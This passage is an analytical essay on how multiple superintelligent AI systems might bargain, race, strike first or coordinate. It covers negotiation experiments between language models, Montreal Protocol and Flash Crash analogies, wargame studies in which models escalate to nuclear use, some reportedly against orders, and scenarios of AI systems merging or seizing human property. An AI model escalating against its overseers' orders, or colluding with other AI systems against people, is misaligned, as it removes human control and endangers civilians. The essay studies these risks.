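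*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic. One possible solution makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period, so that each side can see the others' commitments and withdraw its own. This works only if nobody can make a binding commitment outside the procedure. A reputation for ignoring threats could also help, because rivals gain nothing by threatening a system that never gives in. The danger is greatest among systems that give in to every credible threat. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

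### Evidence from people and simple learning programs

Torges supports the claim about separate training with evidence from human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Henrich and colleagues found in 2005 that average offers from Western university students were usually 42% to 48% of the money, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Another review found that cultures differed in which offers people accepted, but not in how much they offered.

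Most studies have found that people cooperate less and compete more when they play with people from other cultures than with people from their own. Torges treats this as weak evidence, because people may distrust strangers even when they agree about what is fair.

Stastny and colleagues tested the idea on simple learning programs in 2021. One game was a lopsided version of Bach-or-Stravinsky, in which one concert gave the two programs payoffs of 4 and 1 and the other gave them 2 each. The utilitarian rule favours the first concert, the egalitarian rule favours the second, and tossing a coin between the two maximises the Nash product.

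Programs trained separately on the same rule did slightly worse together than programs trained as a pair, and programs trained on different rules did much worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained programs usually cooperated. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, some programs punished partners that followed a different standard of fairness, as if they were cheating.

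The researchers then gave each program a list of acceptable rules and let it switch if its partner seemed to be following a different one. Cooperation failed only when the two lists had no rule in common. But a flexible program paired with a stubborn one ended up following the stubborn one's rule. A developer that expects its rivals to build flexible systems therefore has a reason to build a stubborn one, and two stubborn systems may never agree.

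### How language models bargain

Language models are a more realistic test, since several companies train them separately. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The companies' models had evidently acquired different bargaining habits, as Torges would predict.

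Despite those habits, the three companies' flagship models reached a deal in all 1,440 of their negotiations with each other. But swapping which model bought and which sold changed the buyer's share of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67% of the gains when it bought from the other two models, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27% when it sold to its two rivals.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models' rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, but they were about equally good at games that required coordination. In bargaining games against other models, they typically demanded between 32% and 51% of the total. Most pairs of such demands add up to no more than the total, though two models that each demanded 32% would leave 36%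 unclaimed. Only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other, so the bargaining results are weaker evidence about the strongest models.

Language models may reach agreement so often partly because they readily concede. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that they accepted most offers. They also seem to tend toward equal splits. In Liang and Xu's experiments, impatient buyers got 40% of the gains when theory predicted 13%, and patient buyers got 71% when it predicted 91%.

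This shared tendency makes agreement easier, but the agreements may not be very good. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that models asked for equal amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds they did worse than they could have. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models reached agreement easily, but Claude and GPT-5.4 each found a deal that was both efficient and fair in fewer than 9% of tasks.

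Agreement is less reliable in some other settings. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that 330 of 1,080 negotiations between driving agents ended without a deal. Agents that aimed for fairness generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive ones.

Copies of the same model can also fail to agree. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one Qwen model play the representatives of three groups. One representative, the proposer, chose a plan for all three to vote on. In one game, a failed vote would have left the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative suggested a plan that would raise these to 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead chose one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second group's representative vetoed it.

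In every game, two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan half the time. The model got one approved in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. These failures seem to come from poor reasoning more than from rival ideas of fairness, so a superintelligent system would probably avoid them.

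The experiments support Torges's claim that separately trained systems bargain differently, but so far they have usually ended in an uneven deal instead of no deal. Higher stakes may change that. A soft negotiator in these experiments loses some profit on a sale. If conceding meant permanently losing a large share of the world's resources, governments and companies would have a strong reason to build systems that hold out for better terms.

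Owners may also not realise that their system is getting a poor deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for the company's employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger models got better prices, and people with weaker agents didn't notice they were losing out. Governments would presumably examine a treaty more carefully than employees examine a small purchase, but they may also find it much harder to judge whether the treaty is fair.

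### Would reasonable systems find a shared rule?

Torges considers the objection that advanced systems might reason together about what rule would be fair. Even if they didn't agree on the best rule, they might find one that both could accept. Torges replies that training isn't guaranteed to produce systems that reason this way.

The objection is stronger than this reply makes it seem. Economists have argued about bargaining rules for decades, but they lose nothing by continuing to disagree, whereas A and B lose 100 units of energy. A and B can also limit their losses without agreeing on what is fair.

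For example, if B demands two-thirds of the energy, A could accept slightly less than 75% of the time and refuse otherwise. B would then get slightly less than half the energy on average, so it would gain nothing by inflating its demand. A would get an average benefit of almost 25 instead of 0. But they would still fail to agree more than a quarter of the time, which would be terrible if failure meant war.

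Another approach is to make failure less costly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study agreements that leave both sides at least as well off however they would otherwise have bargained. In one example, two players face a version of chicken. Before they play, they agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let a binding contract decide what they actually do:

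| What A and B choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **A dares, B swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **A swerves, B dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both write "dare", the contract causes a real crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise has both swerve. If they don't both write "dare", B makes a concession worth 8 to A, and A pays B some of the proceeds. Every payoff under the contract is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are the same as before. A and B may each expect the other to back down, and at least one of them must be wrong, but both can see that the contract won't leave them worse off.

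A related idea is to give an AI system something harmless to care about, so that rivals threaten that instead. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to a rival's threat to burn its own money as they would to a threat to hurt their owner. If the rival carried out the threat, only that money would be lost. Extra software around the model and further training both worked better than instructions alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk also suggests that rivals could simulate a war and honour the result.

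These methods depend on reliable commitments, which the parties may not be able to make. If failure becomes less harmful, the parties may also demand more, just as insured people may take more risks. Different improvements may also favour different sides, so the parties might argue about which one to adopt.

### What developers could settle now

Finally, Torges argues that developers should deal with the problem before their systems exist. Suppose two labs each think their system is equally likely to end up as A or B in the energy example. Dividing the energy equally would give each lab an average benefit of 37.5, compared with 33.3 if they equalised the benefits, so both would choose to divide the energy equally. A lab would object only if it were more than two-thirds sure that its system would be B. Once the systems existed, B's owner would know which rule it preferred and have a reason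 to insist on it.

Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting the largest possible share. They also often don't know what the best available deal is, which makes them more willing to explore options together.

This reasoning applies better to rules for future disputes than to the pace of development today. The United States and China may not know whose system will use energy more efficiently, but they know who has more advanced chips, so both can see how differently a pause would affect them. Amodei's five principles for American law concern testing and pace, and none covers how systems from different labs should bargain.

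One remedy is for developers to build compatible systems, which they could do by agreeing on a bargaining rule or on similar training, for example. The other is to build one joint system, which would leave no separate systems to bargain. A joint system differs from the mergers in the previous section because people would agree to it before any separate systems existed.

Torges prefers a joint system, especially in a close race, because it would be harder to back out of and would end the race between the developers involved. But they would still have to agree on what the system should do, and developers who stayed outside could build rival systems. Countries have shared large projects such as CERN and the International Space Station, mostly because they needed each other's money or skills. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects to solve a coordination problem.

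Compatible systems are probably easier to arrange because each lab keeps its own project. Torges expects such agreements to be largely self-enforcing, since nobody benefits when bargaining fails. That seems optimistic, because the experiments by Stastny and colleagues suggest that a lab could gain by secretly making its system more stubborn than the agreed standard. Other labs would therefore need a way to check for this.

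If one lab is clearly ahead, its rivals can see how its system bargains and design theirs to fit. In a close race, each lab may settle on a bargaining rule before it sees what the others have done. Regulators could require developers to test each new system with existing ones in a sealed environment, which would reveal some clashes early. But later systems would have to adapt to the first, so labs would have another reason to hurry.

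### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have sometimes agreed on how to share the gains even when everyone could see who would benefit. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. At the time, companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and many other products.

One proposal was to limit each country's consumption of CFCs, meaning production plus imports minus exports, but European governments wanted to limit only production. According to an oral history from the ADST, which interviews former American diplomats, Europe exported about 40% of the CFCs it made, so it could have met a production limit by cutting exports without reducing supplies to its own users. The final treaty limited both production and consumption.

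Substitutes could replace CFCs in most uses, so countries didn't have to give up refrigerators. That was probably the main reason the dispute was easier to settle. Companies that expected to sell the substitutes also had less reason to oppose a ban.

Production of ozone-depleting chemicals was concentrated in a few countries and companies. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) notes that large chemical firms such as DuPont and ICI helped shape their governments' positions. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included all the major producers.

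The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that this was meant to stop companies from moving their factories to those countries. The restrictions also made membership more valuable as more countries joined, because outsiders had fewer places to trade.

Finally, poorer countries got better terms. The treaty gave them extra time, and in 1990 the members created a fund to help them adopt substitutes. They set its initial budget at $160 million over three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the treaty with ending 99% of the production of these substances.

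Montreal is a useful counterexample to the idea that parties need to be ignorant of who will gain. The Europeans understood very well which formula suited them, but the members could adjust the limits, deadlines and payments until enough countries were satisfied. AI has counterparts to some of these conditions:

| What helped in Montreal | In today's AI race | Among several superintelligent systems |
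|---|---|---|
| **Substitutes** | Weaker or narrower AI could do some of the same work, but wouldn't give the same military advantage | Possible for some resources, such as energy, but not for military superiority |
| **Few producers** | Yes, for both frontier models and advanced chips | Probably at first, but cheaper AI could add more |
| **Trade limits on outsiders** | Possible with chips and access to models, but the United States and China would both have to take part | Weak against a system that can make everything it needs |
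| **Help for poorer members** | Possible through shared access and benefits | Probably affordable, but recipients would need to trust that it would continue |

Dividing the gains is hardest when nothing can compensate one side for what it gives up. Governments could pay India to phase out CFCs more quickly because doing so did not expose it to conquest. Superintelligent systems might reach a similar bargain, with one accepting less energy in return for more minerals. But if a larger share of chips or energy would let one system overpower the rest, no payment could make up for their loss of security, and they might not be able to keep the payment.

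## First strikes and decisions faster than people can follow

A small loss of chips or energy matters most if a rival can exploit it to attack successfully, which depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. When it is, a condition called offence dominance, two parties who both prefer peace may fight because each fears the other will strike first. Strategists call this crisis instability. Unlike a shift in power, it can cause war between sides that are equally strong and expect to remain so.

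### How fear can start a war

Suppose peace is worth 100 to each of two rivals, A and B. A can attack now or wait, but if it waits, B may attack first. The table gives A's payoffs in three situations. The last column shows how likely B's attack must seem to A before A does better by attacking.

| | A attacks first | B attacks first | Chance of B attacking that makes A attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offence dominates** | 90 | 0 | More than 10% |
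| **Defence dominates** | 60 | 50 | More than 80% |
| **The victim can always retaliate** | 5 | 5 | No chance is high enough |

This is an assurance game, and the two sides need more trust to cooperate when offence is dominant. In the first row, A needs to be at least 90% sure that B will cooperate, compared with 20% in the second.

Fear of attack can also reinforce itself. Suppose offence dominates and A thinks there is an 8% chance that B is aggressive, which isn't enough to make A attack. But B may also fear A. If A sees a 5% chance that a peaceful B will attack out of fear, the total risk rises to about 13%, and A attacks. B can work this out too, which gives it more reason to fear A. As Rendall and colleagues point out, even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack.

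Nuclear missiles are very hard to stop, so in one sense they favour the attacker. But each superpower could expect that if it struck first, the other would destroy it in retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit this threat with a central part in preventing total war between them. To gain by striking first, an attacker has to destroy the victim's means of retaliating, which is much harder than destroying its cities.

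Fear of a first strike plays little part in competition among labs today. A lab that releases a better model can take customers from its rivals, but it can't destroy those rivals overnight. A superintelligent system might be able to destroy its rivals that quickly.

### Tyre's conditions

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* quotes Eli Tyre's two conditions for a pre-emptive strike. The first is that some way of fighting favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side. The second is that preparing it takes few resources or is hard to detect. Tyre applied these conditions to stopping other developers' projects, but they also help show when existing superintelligent systems would have reason to strike one another.

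An attacker who can choose how to fight has a large advantage. Suppose there are twenty possible methods and the defender has a 90% chance of being safe against each. If these chances are independent, the defender has only a 12% chance of being safe against all twenty. In past wars, though, success in one area often failed to bring victory. German submarines sank British merchant ships at a terrible rate in early 1917, but Britain organised the ships into convoys and Germany lost the war. Tyre argues that invaders usually want to capture something, which limits the methods they can use. An AI system that wanted to remove a rival permanently might have no such limit.

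The alternative is that the more intelligent side wins. Suppose two AI systems each command a fleet of drones, and one system has better tactics. Resources matter more than intelligence if the other system can make up for its worse tactics with a fleet 10% larger, but intelligence decides the battle if even a fleet ten times as large isn't enough. Systems of nearly equal intelligence would have less reason to strike on these grounds, provided they knew they were nearly equal.

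Nuclear weapons fail the second condition because building them requires large plants that inspectors and spies can find. Cyberattacks meet it easily, since a state can hide code in a rival's networks years before using it. The rival may then enter a confrontation without knowing that it has already lost control of some of its systems.

Tyre's conditions need one addition when the victim could survive long enough to hit back. The ratings here are rough:

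| Weapon | Does attack beat defence? | Cheap or quiet to prepare? | Could it prevent retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear missiles** | Yes | No | Not while submarines stay hidden |
| **Cyberattack** | Often | Yes | Only if it disabled every weapon the victim could use |
| **Engineered pathogen** | Yes, until people have protection | Probably | No, because it takes days to spread and doesn't harm machines |

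None of these weapons clearly passes all three tests today. A superintelligent attacker might invent one that does, or combine several, but Tyre's conditions alone don't show that a first strike would be worthwhile when both rivals can retaliate.

### Building defences first

Superintelligent systems could also make attacks fail. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, to describe the strategy of developing protective technology first.

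Software is a promising place to start. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a program has a limited number of them, and its owner can search the code before anyone else sees it. Programmers can also prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, in a project that took roughly 20 person-years. If AI made such proofs much less work, defenders could remove whole classes of flaws. They would still have to worry about anything the specification left out, such as a faulty chip or an employee who sells a password.

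Biological attacks are harder to defend against quickly. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing, so faster design would have saved little time. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps can work against germs nobody has identified, but governments would have to install them before an attack.

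Defences therefore have to be in place before the means of attack spread. If securing the world's computers takes two years, and others can copy the leading system's ability to attack them after four months, the world is exposed for twenty months. The first owners could shorten that period by using their lead to build defences, provided they trusted one another enough not to use it to build weapons.

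Nuclear deterrents may be easier to protect. AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build defences that stop every missile, but Fearon thinks countermeasures could still protect the deterrent. Simple arithmetic gives his view some support. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 60% chance of destroying them all, and one survivor could destroy many cities. The chances might not be independent, though, since a sensor good enough to find one submarine might find the rest.

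Rendall and colleagues compare speculation about such things to gorillas pondering how people might defeat them. The comparison is more worrying if there is only one superintelligent system, because in a multipolar world another superintelligent system would be hiding the submarines.

Some defences make a first strike more tempting. A perfect missile shield would let its owner attack without fearing retaliation, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason. Software fixes and vaccines are safer to build because a state can share them with its rivals. Intelligence agencies might object to sharing software fixes, since they use the flaws being fixed for spying.

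### When people are too slow

A war between superintelligent systems might also be too fast for people to control. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on each side react to one another and do great harm before anyone can intervene. Even if people formally made the decisions, they might approve whatever their systems recommended because they had no time to check.

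Competition would push governments to let AI systems make military decisions faster than people can follow. Suppose a cyberattack can disable a country's air defences in two minutes, and its generals need ten to understand what is happening. The country will respond too late unless it lets its AI system respond without them. Once it does, its rival has less time to react and more reason to delegate too.

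Delegating these decisions to automated systems leaves nobody to catch mistakes. Suppose each of two systems has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of mistaking something harmless for an attack and responding to it. Over a thirteen-day crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 2.6%. If people caught nine in ten of these mistakes, it would be about 0.3%. A person caught such a mistake in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

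According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments don't cover cyberattacks, and AI systems can still shape the analysis that leaders see before they decide. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep its commitment. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated retaliation, and a weaker state losing ground might want something similar.

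A country that can survive a first strike has much less need to act fast. If its submarines can retaliate next week, its leaders can spend an hour finding out whether an alarm is real. Defences and hidden forces therefore make attacking less attractive and give people time to decide.

Independent systems might not be short of time. A system that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person could do a week's thinking in the ten minutes before a missile landed, and two such systems could negotiate at length. The owners of controlled systems couldn't follow such negotiations, so they would have to rely on instructions they had given beforehand. If the systems fought with software instead of missiles, attacks might come as fast as the systems could think, and even independent systems could run out of time.

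### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, largely because of how trading programs responded to one another. The collapse began when a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose value depends on the shares of 500 large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

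| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| **2:32 pm** | The program starts selling |
| **2:41 to 2:44** | The price of E-Minis falls by about 3% |
| **2:45:13 to 2:45:27** | High-speed traders buy and sell 27,000 contracts, often with one another, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| **2:45:28** | The exchange halts trading in E-Minis for five seconds |
| **2:51** | The program stops selling, several minutes into the recovery |
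| **About 3:00** | Most shares are close to their earlier prices |

The program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. But high-speed traders passing the same contracts back and forth could raise volume to 50,000 without any new buyers, and the program would then sell 4,500. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by 2:45, investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 contracts, while those adding to theirs had bought only about 50,000.

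At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and American shares had briefly lost around $1 trillion in value. Some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels, but investors who had sold at smaller discounts kept their losses.

The five-second halt worked because it gave buyers time to return. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, a futures regulator's response to the crash, calls for more "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short if big news caused the next crash.

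These programs were very simple, and a superintelligent trader would presumably notice that its own sales were destroying the price. The crash is better evidence of how to stop such a spiral, because the exchange could halt every trader at once and cancel trades afterwards. Nobody can halt the United States and China this way, or undo a missile strike. Governments could agree to stop all their systems for an hour after certain warning signs. But a state that had already attacked would gain from the pause, so each would want proof that the other's systems had stopped.

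### Thirteen days in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began on 16 October 1962, when President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That day, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the sites. By 22 October he had chosen a naval blockade instead, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to turn his ships around. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. If Kennedy had needed to decide within an hour, he might well have ordered the bombing.

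Slow communication also made the crisis more dangerous. A long message from Khrushchev on 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. Before Kennedy could answer, a second message arrived with tougher terms. Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance on Radio Moscow, partly because the usual channels were too slow.

Several of the closest calls came on 27 October, and neither leader had ordered them:

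- Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had expected to bomb the missile battery responsible if this happened, but he held off.
- Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.
- American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

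In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and it was working by the end of August. It carried written messages instead of speech, which made mistranslation less likely and gave leaders time to think. Brundage stresses that hotlines came only after the crisis had shown the need for them. The United States and China have begun work on an AI incident hotline before a comparable crisis. But a line that carries messages between people would be too slow for a war that lasted minutes.

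If Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been superintelligent during the Cuban missile crisis, they would probably have understood each other better. Kennedy didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an American invasion, and a better analyst might have worked this out. At 1,000 times human speed, the two leaders could also have fitted thirteen days of deliberation into about 19 minutes, but their ships would have taken just as long to turn around.

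But greater intelligence might have removed some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's reasons for restraint. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and Kennedy was deterred partly because he couldn't be sure of destroying every Soviet missile that could reach America. If he could have located them all, he would have had less reason to hold back, and Khrushchev would have had more reason to fire first. Clever leaders also wouldn't have prevented the incidents of 27 October unless they had better control over distant crews.

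Fear may have helped as well. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) thinks intense fear shaped how both men responded, and suggests that AI systems may reason about nuclear war without it. A system could still avoid nuclear war if it expected a terrible outcome and gave that outcome enough weight. How much weight it gives depends more on its aims than on its intelligence.

### Crises played by language models

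Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 turns in each run. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

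All five models escalated at first and built up their armed forces, even in a scenario that began without conflict. In that scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2.0's. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of twelve newer models, in which models launched nuclear strikes even against orders.

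Payne's study put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Accidents sometimes made a nuclear action more extreme than its player had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident.

The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in about 95% of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's less extreme attacks into it. After one side took a nuclear action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions or surrender.

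GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Payne had in effect designed a game where offence dominates, so we can infer little from the results about how the same models would behave if attacking gave no advantage.

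Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. They asked eight models about 151 situations written by experts, with variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, though the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. In 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some of its five attempts and a non-nuclear one in others.

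Two of the models refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time, but they could only choose to cooperate or refuse. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option in a small sample, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 of those answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power in the last round of a game, against an opponent with no nuclear weapons, so there was no threat of retaliation. The instructions did not mention morality or civilian deaths, and said that the leadership expected to win. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up test, telling it to reason in Japanese cut launches from 93% to 37%, even though the rest of the prompt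 was in English.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results show how much depends on the design:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Jensen and colleagues** | Single questions about many crises | Less than 2% of answers |
| **Payne** | Games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| **Payne** | Games with a deadline | All games |
| **Touchent** | Already winning, and the opponent can't retaliate | All runs in English |

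These percentages don't measure exactly the same thing, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one in a question. Nobody could use them to predict what GPT-5.2, let alone a superintelligent system, would do in a real crisis. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people in the same situations, so their results can't show whether the models were more dangerous than human leaders. The models also had only the information in their prompts, and had no lives or countries to lose.

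The pattern is still a warning to any government thinking of delegating such decisions to AI. GPT-5.2 was most likely to use nuclear weapons when waiting meant losing or when nobody could retaliate, and offence dominance creates both conditions.

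## Whether agreements among AI systems would protect people

AI systems that avoid war, keep their promises to one another and divide the gains without quarrelling could still do great harm to people. Members of a price-fixing cartel cooperate in the same way, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. People would be safe among well-coordinated AI systems only if the agreements protected them and somebody had a reason to enforce those protections.

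### Living under the same law

In *Prefer Law To Values*, a blog post from 2009, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should care less about what AI systems want than about whether they obey the law. Hanson compares the question to choosing a country to move to. Few emigrants study surveys of the locals' values. They look for a place where they can earn a living, buy what they need cheaply and not worry much about robbery. The argument goes like this:

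1. While AI systems are not vastly more capable than people, both gain from trade. If a system can get what it wants only by trading, people needn't care much what it wants.
2. Once the systems are vastly more capable, people will have little to sell. They will be like pensioners choosing where to retire, who mostly need neighbours that respect their property.
3. The systems will need some law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law covers people, they can live on what they own.

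Hanson expects the world to be so rich by then that this income would buy people a "comfortable if not central place" in it. An earlier mailing-list message, *Re: Thinking about the future* (1996), relied on cruder deterrence, in which people would hunt down and kill an AI that broke the law, and perhaps its kin. That works only while people are strong enough to do it, whereas in the later version AI systems could do the policing.

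The most plausible reason for AI systems to police crimes against people is to avoid setting a precedent for crimes against themselves. Suppose ten equally strong systems own 98% of everything and people own the other 2%. If the systems seize people's property and share it, each becomes only about 2% richer, but each may then fear being the next victim. The seizure isn't worth it if abandoning the law gives each system more than a 2% chance of losing everything. On this reasoning, people are safer when they own a smaller share of wealth, because the systems gain less by seizing it. If people owned half of everything, the seizure would double each system's wealth, and only a risk above 50% would deter it.

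The precedent matters only if the systems can't easily distinguish people from themselves. A law that protected only AI systems from robbery would keep the peace among them just as well as one that also protected people. One reader of Hanson's post added that the law would also need effective ways to stop anyone from centralising power.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai replied to Hanson that if AI systems can merge into one, they will have no reason to use laws to keep the peace, let alone the same laws as people. Working to preserve today's legal institutions for their sake would then probably be futile. Dai also thinks a comfortable retirement for people would be a poor outcome, because most of the universe's resources would still go to waste.

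Dai's reply is strong if merging comes early and easily. If merging takes decades, the systems will need some kind of law until then, and Hanson's advice would matter. But people would depend on that law permanently, and it would end at a time they couldn't predict.

### The division of Africa

Colonial history is a useful test of Hanson's argument because weaker peoples have lived beside rival powers that followed laws in dealing with one another. In the early 1880s, an African ruler might have noticed that European states signed treaties, recognised borders and balanced one another's power. The ruler could reasonably have hoped that his or her kingdom could sign treaties too and benefit from the same rules.

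From November 1884 to February 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin to settle their rivalries in Africa. They included the United States and the Ottoman Empire but no African state. The Sultan of Zanzibar wanted to take part, and the organisers didn't invite him. The governments agreed on three main things:

- Traders of all nations could do business freely in the Congo basin and sail on the Congo and Niger rivers.
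- A state that claimed new land on the African coast had to notify the others and establish some real authority there.
- The signatories would look after the well-being of the African population and help to end slavery.

European governments drew most of the map of colonial Africa in the years after the Berlin Conference, in treaties between pairs of rivals. They controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914. Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, but settled. The colonial powers didn't go to war with one another in Africa until the First World War spread there, so their coordination largely succeeded for three decades.

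Nobody was responsible for enforcing the promise to protect Africans. Around the time of the conference, the powers recognised a Congo state that King Leopold II of Belgium controlled personally. His agents had already collected hundreds of treaties from local chiefs. His officials later took hostages and flogged and killed people to make villages collect rubber. Estimates of the deaths are very uncertain but run into the millions. In 1903, Britain asked the other signatories to take up the abuses, but it got little response. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908, after missionaries, journalists and a former shipping clerk campaigned against him for years.

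Treaties didn't protect King Jaja of Opobo, in what is now Nigeria. In 1884 he accepted British protection only after the British removed a clause on free trade. He kept control of the local palm oil trade, and in 1887 a British consul invited him to talks aboard a warship and then deported him. Britain would have risked a war by treating a French governor this way. European law restrained the powers where a victim could retaliate, which people would be unable to do in the later period of Hanson's argument.

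One important weakness of the analogy is that people build AI systems, train them and own the chips they run on, whereas Africans did not build the European empires or choose what Europeans would care about. Developers can test a system and change it before it becomes powerful. If they succeed in making it care about people, its agreements with other systems could protect people even where no law requires that protection.

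This advantage belongs mainly to the few companies and governments that build the systems. Most of the world's population has no say in how American and Chinese labs train their models, so its position would be closer to that of Africans in 1885. Africans at least had some leverage, because colonial governments needed them as workers, porters and soldiers. People might have no such leverage over superintelligent systems with enough robots to do that work.

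### Software that learns to collude

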